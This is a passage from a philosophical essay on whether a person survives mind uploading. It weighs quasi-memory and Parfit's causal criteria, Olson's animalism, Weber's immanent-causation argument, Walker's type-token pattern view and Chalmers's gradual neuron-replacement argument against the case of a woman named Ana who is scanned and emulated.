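The usual answer is to replace memory with quasi-memory, which doesn't presuppose identity. Shoemaker (1970) introduced the idea in *Persons and Their Pasts*, and Parfit adopted it. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience. The definition requires only that somebody had the experience, so we can apply it without first knowing who did. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

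In Parfit's example, Jane lets surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. When she wakes up, she seems to remember being in Venice and seeing lightning fork and strike both a bell-tower and the red funnel of a passing tug. Jane has never been to Italy, but Paul remembers the lightning and has kept the newspaper that reported it. So Jane shouldn't dismiss the memory as a hallucination, and she knows how the lightning looked to Paul.

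As Roache (2006) puts it, a quasi-memory of doing something lets me infer that somebody did it, and whether that person was me is a further question. Jane doesn't become Paul by acquiring a few quasi-memories of his experiences. The Psychological Criterion requires overlapping chains of very many such connections, along with other kinds of psychological connection, and none of these presupposes that one person is involved throughout. I think this answers the charge of circularity. It doesn't show that the theory is true, since someone could accept that quasi-memories exist and still think that being the same person consists in something else.

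### What has to cause the memories

A fall knocks a climber unconscious, and his companion later tells him what he shouted just before it. Years later the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. Although he did hear it, Parfit treats it as well established that people never remember their last few experiences before being knocked out, so the apparent memory must come from what his companion told him. Because this doesn't count as remembering, the theory needs a condition about causes. Parfit distinguishes three versions of this condition. The Narrow version accepts only the normal cause, the Wide version any reliable cause, and the Widest version any cause.

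The normal cause of memory includes the continued existence of the brain. The machines destroyed Ana's brain, so on the Narrow version the emulation isn't Ana, however accurate it is. The traveller to Mars would also be dead, even though the Replica has a living brain.

Ana's case meets the Wide version's requirement that a reliable process carry her psychology over to the emulation. Had she grown up by the sea instead of in a city, the machines would have recorded different connections between her neurons, and the emulation would have woken up remembering the sea. Each later stage is reliable too. An AI that keeps several copies of her file and checks them against one another may well preserve her memories better than her own brain would have over the same years.

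It is less clear whether Ana survives on the Wide version if the AI keeping her file preserved it faithfully but would have made her more cheerful for a buyer who paid enough, and no such buyer ever came. If a courier delivers a letter intact but would have forged it for a bribe, the sender's letter has arrived, but we would hesitate to call the courier reliable. Ana's survival might then depend on the AI's attitude to offers that nobody made. Early scanners raise a similar problem. Suppose a machine working in a hurry ruined 999 of every thousand brains but happened to scan Ana's perfectly. On the Wide version, she would apparently be dead, while a woman with an equally perfect scan from a better machine would be alive.

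The Widest version, which allows any cause, avoids both results. Parfit prefers it, and elsewhere in the book he compares an unreliable cause to a treatment that does nothing for most patients but completely cures a few. Those few are as healthy as they would be after a dependable cure. That seems right to me as far as it goes, and it would be odd for Ana's survival to depend on how other people's scans turned out.

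Even if any cause is allowed, a quasi-memory still has to depend on the experience it is a memory of. Suppose the scan lost Ana's memory of a birthday party, and the AI filled the gap by guessing from other guests' photographs. If it guessed right, the emulation would seem to remember a party that Ana attended, but it would be in the climber's position, because nothing from Ana's own experience of the party had reached it. If a mind matched hers by pure coincidence, none of its apparent memories would depend on her experiences.

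Parfit's case against the Narrow version rests partly on an analogy with artificial eyes. A lens and a small computer might send the same signals down a blind man's optic nerve that his eyes used to send. His visual experiences would again depend on the light from the things in front of him. Even if seeing requires the normal cause, so that he doesn't count as seeing, what he has is just as good, both for finding out what is there and for enjoying it. Parfit says continuity with an unusual cause is likewise just as good as continuity with its normal cause.

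He rightly calls this a partial analogy. It supports the claim that what links Ana to the emulation is as good as ordinary continuity, which bears on whether she has lost anything worth caring about. It gives less support to the claim that the emulation is Ana. Nobody doubts that the man with the artificial eyes is the man who went blind, so the example can't show what happens when the new mechanism is supposed to continue a person rather than an organ.

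### Changing bodies at the hospital

Shoemaker tried to close that gap in a 1984 book written with Richard Swinburne. He imagines a society in which radiation makes every human body fail after a few years, so the inhabitants keep duplicate bodies, grown from their own cells, in shielded vaults. Periodically, each person goes to hospital, where a machine transfers the complete state of their brain to the brain of a duplicate, and the staff then burn the old body. The inhabitants find this procedure, which Shoemaker calls brain-state transfer, as routine as having their teeth cleaned, and they take for granted that the patient who went in is the one who comes out.

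He gives two reasons for agreeing with them. One is that they seem to have our concept of a person. They apply the word "person" to the same beings as we do, and like us they connect being the same person with owning property, keeping promises and deserving punishment. They also know exactly what the machine does, so it is hard to say which fact they have got wrong. Someone who thinks that people are living organisms will answer that a whole society could be wrong about this, and I don't think the story can rule that out. It does show that the practice could work without anybody being confused about the procedure.

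Shoemaker's other reason comes from functionalism, which defines a mental state partly by its effects on the same person's later states and actions. An intention to write to one's sister, for example, tends to produce a letter when combined with beliefs about where she lives. After a transfer, the intention formed in the old body produces the letter in the new one, just as it would have done without the transfer. If mental states belong to one person when they are disposed to work together like this over time, the states before and after the transfer belong to one person.

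Ana has to rely on this second reason. No society around her treats uploads as survivors, and the machines that scanned her may not care who the emulation is. But once the emulation is running, Ana's half-finished plans guide what it does next, as they would have guided her. A functionalist who already grants that the emulation has a mind therefore has a reason to think that the mind is Ana's. The argument still needs the clause against rivals, because a plan copied into two people could guide both of them.

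### Does she only seem to remember?

The strongest objection is that all of this about causes is true but beside the point, because the emulation wasn't at Ana's wedding. It began when a computer started running, long after she got married. It has an excellent record of the wedding, felt from the inside, but it is wrong to think that the wedding was its own. Butler says something similar about living beings in general. He holds that what a being has done and suffered is true of it regardless of what it remembers, and that remembering "can make no Alteration in the Truth of past Matter of Fact".

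Locke couldn't rule out that a mind might remember, as its own, something that it never did and that someone else perhaps did. He thought that reward and punishment follow consciousness, so a person could then be punished for someone else's act, and he trusted that God was too good to allow this. Nobody can trust an AI that has taken over the world in that way. It could put one prisoner's memory of a murder into another prisoner's emulation, which would then feel guilty for what the first prisoner did.

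Parfit gives an example that looks even worse for Ana. In a variant of his story, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth. Just before he presses the button, the traveller thinks "Snow is falling". The Replica wakes on Mars, seems to remember having just had that thought, and adds "So it must be cold". It seems to the Replica that one thinker had both thoughts, but the traveller had the first and the Replica had only the second. The emulation might similarly wake up, finish a sentence that Ana began under sedation, and wrongly believe that it had begun the sentence itself.

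But in Parfit's example we know that the Replica is mistaken because the traveller is still in the cubicle on Earth. In Ana's case there is no surviving original, so the objector needs some other reason to say that the emulation only seems to remember. The objector can't argue that the emulation didn't exist at the time of the wedding, because if it is Ana, it did. The dispute is over whether starting the computer created a new person or began a new stage of Ana's life.

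The objector could say that real remembering needs the same brain or the same living body. That is a serious position, but it is a rival theory of what people are and needs its own argument. Or he could say that real remembering needs the same soul, or some other subject of experience that exists separately from the brain and mental events. Parfit replies that we have no evidence of such things. Locke and Kant had both noticed that a series of souls could pass memories from one to the next without anyone being able to tell from the inside. If that happens, and being the same person requires having the same soul, each of us may already have died several times without knowing it.

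The comparison with delusion doesn't help the objector either. A patient who thinks he is Napoleon has apparent memories of Austerlitz that didn't come from Napoleon's mind. The emulation's memories come from Ana's experiences by way of her brain, in full detail, and she would have had the same ones if she had woken up in her own bed. So I don't think "only seems to remember" adds a separate objection. It asserts that Ana is dead, which still needs an argument.

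### Whether Ana survives on this theory

On the Wide and Widest versions, Ana survives. She lost consciousness when the machines sedated her and regained it in the computer, as the traveller did on Mars. On the Narrow version, she died with her brain, and the emulation is a new person who has her memories.

The conclusion that the simulation is the same person depends on the emulation being conscious and on the assumptions that make Ana's case an easy one. On the Wide version, the process must also be reliable for other people. Most importantly, the conclusion assumes that psychological links are what make someone the same person.

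Someone who accepts that assumption will find it hard to stop at the Narrow version, because requiring the normal cause makes no difference to anything Ana would remember, want or do. In most cases, the Narrow version also gives the same answers as a theory on which a person survives as long as enough of her brain does. If the reason for requiring the normal cause is that the brain itself matters, then Ana's survival depends on her brain rather than her memories.

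## Can a living organism or a brain survive as a running program?

Philosophers who reject the psychological theory often hold that Ana was a particular living thing, or a part of one, and that the machines destroyed it. On their views, she died during the scan and would still be dead even if the emulation were conscious and remembered everything.

### The view that we are animals

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism and lasts exactly as long as that organism does. Paul Snowdon gave the view its name, and Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson are its other best-known defenders. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) claims that you and a certain organism are one thing, so whatever happens to it happens to you. This is a stronger claim than that you have an animal body, which is all some people mean when they say they are animals. Olson acknowledges that Plato, Descartes,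 Locke and Kant all denied his view, and he guesses that nine in ten philosophers now writing about personal identity either deny it or say things that conflict with it.

Animalists can accept that some people might not be animals. Olson allows that gods or angels, if there were any, might be people without being organisms. An animalist can therefore agree that Ana's emulation is a person who thinks, suffers and deserves the same treatment as anyone else, while denying that this person is Ana.

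Olson (2015) points out in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?* that animalists start by asking what we are, while Locke's followers start by asking what it takes for us to go on existing. The second question suits stories about teletransporters and hospitals, where it is easy to feel that the person goes wherever the memories go. But a person who can go from a body to a computer must be some kind of thing, and Olson complains that Locke's followers seldom say what kind. They can hardly say that she is an animal, because every human animal starts out as an embryo with no mind, so continuity of mind can't be what keeps the animal in existence.

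### The thinking animal

Olson's main argument has three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.

It follows that you are the animal. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks Ana was not an animal has to reject one of its premises.

Few people want to deny that animals exist. A philosopher might do so by holding that no material things exist, or that nothing can survive losing a part. On the second view an organism couldn't last, because it constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings. But these views also rule out most of the other things we might be, such as parts of animals.

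The second premise looks just as safe. The animal in the chair has a healthy brain and a long education, and it is hard to see what would stop it from using them. Olson adds in *To be human is to be animal*, an essay for general readers, that dogs can recognise their homes and remember where they left a ball, and that human animals are clearly no less capable. Shoemaker nevertheless denies that organisms think. On the functionalist account behind his hospital story, anything with mental states must be able to change bodies, and no organism can. His view is consistent, but it means that the organism in Ana's chair has no more of a mind than a tree. Most people would rather give up one of Shoemaker's assumptions.

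Rejecting the third premise means accepting that there are two thinkers in the chair. When Ana wonders what to have for lunch, so does the animal. When she concludes that she is a person and not an animal, the animal reaches the same conclusion for the same reasons, and it is wrong. Ana then cannot tell whether she is the one making the mistake. Some philosophers say that for everyday purposes we count the two as one. Harold Noonan suggests that "I" refers only to persons, so that when the animal says "I am a person" it is truly saying that Ana is one. This removes the mistake but leaves both thinkers. Brueckner and Buford (2009), in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, contend that the argument itself relies on an implausible premise about knowledge.

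Another worry is that the argument proves too much. The philosopher Dean Zimmerman notes that other terms, such as "mere body", can replace "human animal" and still leave premises with some plausibility. Some critics say that each animal occupies the same place as a thinking body that is not an animal, so the same reasoning would show that we are not animals. Olson (2004), in *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*, replies that their argument fails for reasons that don't apply to his own. Either way, the substitution doesn't help Ana, because a body can't move into a computer any more than an animal can.

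### What animalists would say about the scan

If Ana was an animal, the machines killed her. No scan, destructive or not, turns an organism into information. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, remarks that you couldn't point to a computer and say that it had once been an embryo of a few dozen cells. A better scan wouldn't change this, and neither would adding a model of Ana's heart and lungs to the emulation, because a model of an organism isn't the organism that died.

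Suppose the machines had removed and sliced only Ana's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain on which thought and memory depend, and had kept the rest of her alive. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) explains that for animalists, even a human animal on life support with no possibility of consciousness is still one of us. On their view, Ana would be the unconscious patient, even while the emulation carried on with her plans. In the base case nothing is left alive, so she is dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that animalists disagree about what keeps an animal in existence. Most think it ends when its life does, but a few think it can continue for a while as a corpse, and even they would identify Ana with her remains rather than the emulation.

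People who expect Ana to wake up in the computer often overlook that, on their view, she was never an organism. If she can move into a computer when a machine copies information about her brain, then she can do something no organism can do. Even before the scan, the animal that seemed to be Ana must have been something else. Olson stresses that the same reasoning applies to all of us now, not only after an upload.

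### The transplant objection

Surgeons move Ana's cerebrum into the empty head of another woman. The patient who wakes up remembers Ana's childhood and asks for Ana's sister. Most people think this is Ana with a new body. But no animal has moved with the cerebrum, because one animal has lost an organ and another has gained it. If Ana went with the cerebrum and the animal stayed behind, Ana was never that animal. According to *The Remnant-Person Problem*, the most common objection to animalism is that it conflicts with widespread beliefs about cases like this.

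Olson accepts that the woman who wakes up isn't Ana, and explains why we are tempted to think she is. Outside science fiction, anyone who has your memories and character is the same animal as you, so having them is excellent evidence of being you. We then mistake this evidence for what makes someone you. He also thinks our judgments about real cases support his view. Relatives of a patient in a persistent vegetative state may feel that his life has lost its value, but they don't ordinarily think that the organism in the bed is something other than him. People looking at an ultrasound picture of a 12-week-old foetus find it easy to believe that it will one day go to school. Olson asks his readers to weigh accepting that Ana stays behind in the transplant case against accepting that there are no animals, that no animal thinks, or that a second thinker shares their chair.

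Parfit found the explanation weak. A theorist might claim that people survive exactly as long as their fingerprints stay the same. If we objected that someone would obviously still exist after a surgeon reshaped their fingertips, the theorist could answer that we think so only because people with the same brain nearly always have the same fingerprints. Nobody would accept this answer, and Parfit is right that we should judge rival theories by the cases in which they disagree. But Olson isn't quite in the fingerprint theorist's position. He has a separate argument for his theory, so his explanation only has to show how we could have missed that argument's conclusion.

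Even if the transplant objection succeeds, it does little to show that Ana survived. People believe that she would go with her transplanted cerebrum because it is the organ she thinks with and it would still be working in another head, but the machines destroyed hers.

### The part that does the thinking

Late in life, Parfit argued in a lecture that each of us is the conscious, thinking part of a human animal, not the animal itself. He took this partly from Jeff McMahan, whose embodied mind view is that we are minds, and that a mind lasts as long as enough of its brain can still produce consciousness. McMahan's view differs from both the psychological theories and animalism. He thinks that someone with advanced dementia who has lost nearly all her memories and traits still exists if the same brain supports some experience.

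Parfit uses this idea to answer the thinking-animal argument. An animal sneezes by having a nose, and nobody concludes that two things are sneezing. Likewise, an animal thinks by having a part that thinks. Ana is that part, and the animal thinks only in the sense that it has her. To avoid confusion about who "I" refers to, Parfit distinguishes "Inner-I", which refers to the thinker, from "Outer-I", which refers to the animal. It usually doesn't matter which we mean.

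Parfit also imagines a case that animalists find awkward. Doctors remove his cerebrum and keep it working on a support system, with a device that lets it spell out messages. It claims to be Parfit and starts dictating the rest of his book. A cerebrum on a support system doesn't seem to be an animal. If animalists say that it is a new thinker, they have to explain how the doctors created one merely by disconnecting an organ, and why it should vanish when they connect the organ to another body. If they say that this thinker was there all along, then there were two thinkers before the operation. According to Parfit, Olson admits that the problem has no obvious solution, but doesn't think it favours any rival view.

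Parfit also cites a real gravestone. Nancy Cruzan's cerebrum stopped working in 1983, and her body lived on in a vegetative state until 1990, when her parents won the right to have doctors withdraw her feeding tube. Her gravestone gives 1983 as the year she "departed" and 1990 as the year she was "at peace". This counts against the claim that relatives always identify the patient with the living organism.

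Olson objects that if we were brains, we would be about four inches tall and weigh about three pounds. Parfit replies that we often speak loosely of ourselves. Someone whose trousers are muddy will say that he has been splashed, and if we are the thinking parts of our bodies, we can similarly describe the body's height and weight as our own. This explains how we talk, but many people will still find it odd to be told that, strictly speaking, they don't have legs.

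Animalists and McMahan disagree about what happens when a cerebrum is moved into another head, and about whether Nancy Cruzan died in 1983 or 1990, but they agree that a person would not survive by being scanned and simulated. A brain is a physical object like a kidney, and Olson says uploading one is no more possible than uploading an animal. Parfit also denied that the person would survive. In the lecture he applied the Narrow version of his criterion, on which the Replica on Mars isn't the traveller, though he still thought replication would be as good as ordinary survival.

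### Why a new brain would not be the old one

The brain replaces its own matter all the time, but Olson argues that a material thing can change all its parts only over time, not all at once. A shoe or a dog can't be sent by telegraph, however detailed the message, because at least some of the old matter has to travel.

Weber defends this rule in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* by arguing that a thing that goes on existing must be the main cause of its own later states, which philosophers call immanent causation. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and we shaped the same dust into the same form, we would have made a replica, because today's sculptor would be responsible for its shape. Slow replacement is different because new parts have time to become old ones. In Weber's example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three units of time. After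 ten units, 97 parts are old if one part is replaced per unit, 85 if five are, and 70 if ten are. If all 100 are replaced at once, none are old, and the object has been replaced by another.

On this account, Ana might have lived if the machines had replaced her neurons with chips over several weeks. Each batch of chips would have joined a working brain and helped to produce its next state. Weber thinks that one brain would then have slowly turned from flesh into silicon, and that on a brain-based view its owner could have survived. A chip brain built from a scan could be exactly like the one this process produces, but its first state would come from a file and a factory. Survival must fail at some point between a replacement that takes weeks and one that takes an instant. Weber accepts that this leaves either a sharp cut-off or a range of cases with no definite answer, and says that we already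 face the same choice with ships and cars.

Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi are more pessimistic. In *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), they argue, as Olson summarises it, that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things can't have such gaps. In the base case, the gap lasts from the scan until somebody starts the emulation. If Ana woke up in the computer, she would have stopped existing in one place and started existing in another, without existing in between. Olson also rejects uploading, but he says he can't understand their argument that such gaps are impossible. He suspects that the requirement of immanent causation rules them out instead.

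The gap by itself does look like the weaker objection. A watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together seems to be the same watch, even if there was no watch while the pieces lay on the bench. It survives the gap because its pieces are the same ones, whereas Ana's emulation has none of her pieces. In a later reply to Chalmers, Schneider and Corabi extended their pessimism to gradual uploading, arguing that it raises exactly the same issues. Weber's argument directly challenges that.

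All these arguments depend on the assumption that a person is a material thing that persists as statues and watches do. Weber grants that his conclusion depends on a disputed view of personal identity. A follower of Locke can agree that the brain is gone but say that Ana's survival never depended on it. *Personal Ontology* (2024) raises a similar doubt while relying less on any one view of personal identity. It argues that, whatever we are now, copying someone's mental states to a computer seems unlikely to move her there.

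### Statues and clay

Lynne Rudder Baker tried to keep the idea that we are material things while allowing us to change bodies. If a sculptor squashes a clay statue, the statue is gone but the lump of clay remains, so the statue and the lump are two things, although they share all their matter. Baker says that the clay constitutes the statue, and that an organism constitutes a person in much the same way. In her view, something is a person because it has a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself.

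This gives Ana a way to survive. A statue whose arm is replaced comes to be made of a different lump. Similarly, a person might go from being constituted by an organism to being constituted by part of a computer. Olson confirms that both Baker and Shoemaker believe that we are constituted by organisms and can survive without any of the old matter, but he objects that they never explain how. If it seems absurd that a material object could be dictated over the telephone, saying that objects of our kind are an exception doesn't help.

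Baker's own condition also leaves open whether Ana survived. The emulation would have to have Ana's first-person perspective, not a new one exactly like it, and Baker thought nobody could give an informative account of what makes a perspective the same one.

### Souls and further facts

Richard Swinburne, Shoemaker's co-author, thinks that a person has an immaterial soul and goes wherever that soul goes. He supports this by imagining that a surgeon will put the left half of your brain into one body and the right half into another, and that both patients will wake up with many of your memories. He argues that you could know everything about the tissue and the memories and still wonder which patient, if either, would be you. Since this seems to be a real question, he concludes that its answer must be a fact beyond the physical and psychological ones. Parfit called such views further-fact views.

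If Swinburne is right, two worlds could match in every atom and every apparent memory, yet Ana could wake up in the computer in one and a stranger in the other. No test could tell the two worlds apart, and the emulation could not tell which one it was in any better than anyone else. Swinburne's conclusion depends on the assumption that the question "which one would be me?" must have an answer. Parfit rejected that assumption but thought most of us share it without noticing. We think that if we are about to lose consciousness, it must be either true or false that we will wake up again. This may be why a detailed account of what happened to Ana can seem to leave out whether she survived.

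### Who should fear tomorrow's torture?

Most people who think that Ana wakes up in the computer rely on how natural this seems. Bernard Williams's 1970 paper *The Self and the Future* gives a reason to distrust that reaction. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that extracts the information from each brain and puts it into the other. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that one of the resulting people will receive a large sum of money and the other will be tortured, and asks A to choose, on selfish grounds, who gets which. If A asks for the money to go to B's body, the person who wakes up in B's body remembers making that choice and is pleased. It seems obvious that A and B have swapped bodies.

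Williams then describes what happens to A's body in another way. Someone who has you in his power tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are terrified. He adds that you will lose your memory first, but this is no comfort, because you can easily imagine being in pain without remembering who you are. He says that he will also change your character and then give you false memories, which a machine will copy from a real person's brain. Finally, he says that the other person will receive your memories in return. It never seems reasonable to stop being afraid. Yet by the end he has described exactly what happened to A, and this time it seems that A stays in his old body and suffers.

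The procedure is the same, so at least one of these reactions is mistaken. Williams leaned towards the second and thought A would do better to have the pain inflicted on the person in B's body, though he admitted the choice was risky.

Ana's captors could frighten or reassure her in the same way, by how they describe the procedure. They could tell her that she will fall asleep and wake up inside a computer, where they will hurt her. Or they could say that they will drug her, slice up her brain, throw away her body and later start a program that screams as she would have screamed. The first description would make her dread what came after the sedative, while the second would make her dread the sedative itself and perhaps feel sorry for whoever was in the program. The teletransporter and hospital stories resemble the first description, since somebody goes to sleep in one place and wakes up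 in another. How easily we imagine the traveller waking up on Mars is therefore weak evidence that he does.

The second version of Williams's story doesn't establish the opposite. His torturer says "you" at every stage, which assumes that the victim survives all the changes. The stages are also small, and someone might keep agreeing that the next change makes no difference until the changes together have made a large one. Parfit thought that in the middle of such a series there might be no answer to who the resulting person is. Ana's case also lacks what makes the second version so frightening, a living body left for the torturer to hurt. Once her body is gone, fear can't show that she stayed with it. Animalists therefore need the thinking-animal argument, or something as good, to show that she did not go anywhere else.

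## Is a person a pattern that can be stored and run again?

Animalists say that Ana stayed behind because an organism can't travel as information. Some enthusiasts for uploading reply that she was never the organism or any other material object. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a patient whose mind ends up in a computer simulation, which a surgeon then connects to a new body. Moravec thought the patient would survive. He relied on a distinction quoted on the philosophy blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009). On the body-identity position, a person lasts only as long as the body's material does. He preferred the pattern-identity position, on which a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. He wrote that "if the process is preserved, I am preserved" and called the rest "mere jelly."

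Moravec supported this by pointing out that our bodies keep replacing their atoms anyway. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same point in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), claiming that none of the stuff he was made of a month earlier remained, only its organisation. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the molecules change every millisecond. He suggested that he might be "a pattern of matter and energy that persists in time".

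The stream example shows that something can outlast its matter, which animalists already accept, since organisms replace their matter too. It doesn't show that having the right pattern is enough for survival. If water happened to form exactly the same ripples around similar rocks in another valley, nobody would say that the first ripples had moved there. Kurzweil saw a related problem. He expected that a machine would one day scan him and build a copy that nobody could tell from the original, and in *Who am I + What am I* he acknowledged that this copy would share his pattern. *Dualism Through Reductionism*, an essay that tells a story much like Moravec's, calls the worry that the machine has made only a copy an "understandable misconception", which it attributes to people being used to associating each person with one irreplaceable piece of meat. That may explain the worry about people,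 but the same worry arises for the ripples, where no meat is involved.

The pattern view usually agrees with the psychological theory about uploading. On the psychological theory, Ana wakes in the computer because her earlier mental states caused the later ones, while on a pure pattern view the emulation is Ana because of its organisation, however that organisation came about. The two views disagree about Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin, whose mental states were not caused by his. Someone who thinks the right organisation is enough has to say that, from Chalmers's own point of view, it makes no important difference whether a murderer kills him or the twin. Chalmers places this position at one extreme of the possible views, with the view that nobody survives the replacement of a single molecule at the other.

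### The play and the manuscript

The philosopher Charles Peirce noticed that the word "the" usually appears about twenty times on a printed page, although English has only one word "the". Philosophers call the one word a type and the twenty printed marks its tokens. Similarly, two copies of *Moby-Dick* are two tokens of one type, the novel. The copies may have different stains, and one can be damaged without damaging the novel.

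Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that a person is a pattern that can be stored and run again. Shakespeare's handwritten *Hamlet* disappeared long ago, but we can still read *Hamlet*. Similarly, each of us has a token, which is a physical object that can be destroyed, and a type, which is abstract and can be embodied by other tokens. Walker thinks that those who require the same body are right about tokens and that psychological theorists are right about types. In Ana's case, the machines destroyed the only token and later started a second one of the same type, so the type survived. If buyers ran several emulations, there would be several tokens of one type, and the theory's ability to describe such cases is a large part of its appeal.

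Parfit thought that only the type matters, but Walker thinks that losing the token is a real loss, though sometimes one worth accepting. In one of his examples, aliens offer you either a lost play in Shakespeare's own hand or a copy by one of his assistants. You would take the original, unless its last two pages were missing. Then the aliens warn you that within twelve hours you will have a stroke that will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, provided that only one of the two bodies survives. Most people Walker has asked would rather the replica survived. He argues that because the choice is purely selfish, and you would prefer life after the stroke to death, you must expect to survive as the replica. Someone could accept this offer and still consistently refuse a trip in the teletransporter,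 where she would give up her token just to avoid three weeks on a spaceship.

A commenter in Gwern's *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker*, an online discussion of the paper, gives a good reply. The commenter accepts the aliens' offer but denies that the replica would be the same person. Some things might matter more than being the same person, and this might be one of those cases. Walker's condition that the choice is selfish doesn't rule this out, because the two sides also disagree about what a selfish person should want.

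The example fits Ana's situation quite well. If the machines were about to boil the oceans, her body was as doomed as the stroke patient's brain, and a scan was the best offer left. Walker could say that she should have preferred it to nothing, even though the machines offering it had also caused the disaster. But if they could easily have left her alone, they destroyed a healthy token and gave her nothing in return.

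Walker also imagines discovering that aliens have been replacing us for as long as our species has existed. Every night, their machinery vaporises each sleeper and beams down an exact duplicate, because radiation left over from an ancient war would otherwise kill us within three days. If survival required the same body, everyone would be less than a day old. Walker expects that we would still look after our children and use our driving licences. A commenter compares this to learning that the atomic number of the metal in our jewellery had been changing all along. We would conclude that gold had never been defined by its atomic number, and we wouldn't accuse the jeweller of fraud. But gold is in fact the element with atomic number 79, and the story doesn't change that. Similarly, people whom aliens had always replaced overnight might use "the same person" in a sense that allows for replacement,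 while we might not.

Another commenter doubts that people have types at all. Written texts have them because readers share conventions about what counts, so a copyist keeps the spelling and ignores the handwriting. If we found an alien message we couldn't read, we would have to duplicate the whole object, because we wouldn't know which features carried the meaning. No convention settles which features of Ana are the text and which are the handwriting. But a functionalist doesn't need one, because some differences in Ana's brain would change what she thought and did and others wouldn't, whether or not anybody wanted to copy her. The machines could therefore be mistaken about which differences matter.

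### Can a pattern suffer?

Olson thinks the pattern view is impossible to take seriously. If Ana is literally a pattern, and the same pattern can be in a brain and later in a computer, then she is what philosophers call a universal, something that many objects can share, as many flowers share one colour. But universals don't change. If you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change their pattern, but the square pattern doesn't become circular. Ana did change when she fell asleep and woke up, and when her pain went away. Olson concludes that nothing that is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep could be a pattern.

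He also asks which pattern she would be. Her body had many, including the arrangement of her limbs and the movement of food through her gut, and he can't see what would make just one of them conscious. Even if being conscious consists in having a certain pattern, the conscious thing is whatever has the pattern, and that was an organism.

It is also hard to see how anyone could kill a pattern. If a novel is an abstract object like a number, *Moby-Dick* would still exist after someone burned every copy. If Ana is that sort of object, the machines could have deleted her scan without ending her existence, and no murder has ever ended anyone's. A pattern theorist could say that a person exists only while something embodies her, but he would then need to explain why that is true of people if it isn't true of numbers.

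Walker replies that the nature of types is puzzling, but no more puzzling for people than for plays. Even philosophers who deny that abstract objects exist have some way of saying that two people have read the same play, and he thinks the same account will work for persons. This answers doubts about whether types exist, but not Olson's objection that types can't do what people do. People think, and the comparison with plays doesn't explain how a type could do that, because a play doesn't have to think.

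Others accept that identity is abstract. Keith Wiley, who defends uploading, writes in an essay for Carboncopies that personal identity is "more like a Platonic type" than a token. He also denies that minds are located anywhere. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) say that brains instantiate minds, and that this commits them at most to a mild form of property dualism. According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, argues that hopes of moving into a computer depend on treating the mind dualistically, which is inconsistent with the materialism that transhumanists profess. Wiley could avoid Olson's objection by saying that the token does the thinking and the type only makes it Ana's thinking. But then the machines destroyed the token that felt Ana's pain.

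Defenders of the pattern view could say instead that Ana is the pattern in action, as Moravec's word "process" suggests, but this would no longer explain how she could get into a computer. On this view, a person may be like the running of a program, which calculates things, and not like the program on a disk, which doesn't. Olson doesn't object to calling people instances of patterns, since every concrete object is an instance of some pattern. But one instance of Ana's pattern was in her skull until the machines stopped it, and another began later on different hardware.

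A defender could point to chess, where two players can adjourn a game, write down the position, and finish it a year later on another board. It is still the same game, and strangers who happened to play the same moves would be playing a different one. So a concrete activity can sometimes survive as a written record and continue in new material. But it is the same game because the second session continues the first, not because the positions match. The psychological theory requires that kind of causal link, and the pure pattern view leaves it out. The comparison also has a weakness that should worry Ana's friends, because the players existed all year, whereas nobody remained to resume Ana's life after the machines stopped her brain.

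### Replacing Dave's brain

Chalmers offers an argument for uploading that doesn't mention types or plays. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. They replace another 1% a month later, and so on for 100 months, until none of the original brain is left. Chalmers assumes that Dave stays conscious throughout, for the reasons he gave in the case of Joe. Let Dave₀ be Dave before the first operation and Daveₙ the person after n months. Then:

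1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

The second premise just applies the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The first is plausible because it is hard to believe that changing 1% of someone's brain could turn them into someone else. Anyone who does believe it can consider smaller changes, down to a single neuron, and would then have to accept that losing one neuron can kill a person. Since neurons die in all of us, it would follow that some of us might already have died this way without noticing.

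Arguments that proceed by small steps can go wrong. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. A critic could therefore say that survival comes in degrees and that the surgeons kill Dave gradually. Chalmers accepts that this view is possible but sees no good reason to think that Dave is slowly dying rather than surviving. Our brains also replace their own matter over the years, so if the critic is right about Dave, we would have to ask whether that is slowly killing us.

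Next, Chalmers speeds up the surgery so that it takes hours, with Dave awake all the time. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next, and therefore through the whole operation. That gives a single stream of consciousness, and Chalmers thinks a single stream is very strong evidence of a single person. Minutes seem no different in principle from hours. Once the operation takes only seconds, each step replaces a large piece of the brain, and he admits that the case for an unbroken stream is weaker. The limit is a surgeon who replaces the whole brain at once. This leads to a second argument:

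1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. Therefore, Dave survives instant uploading.

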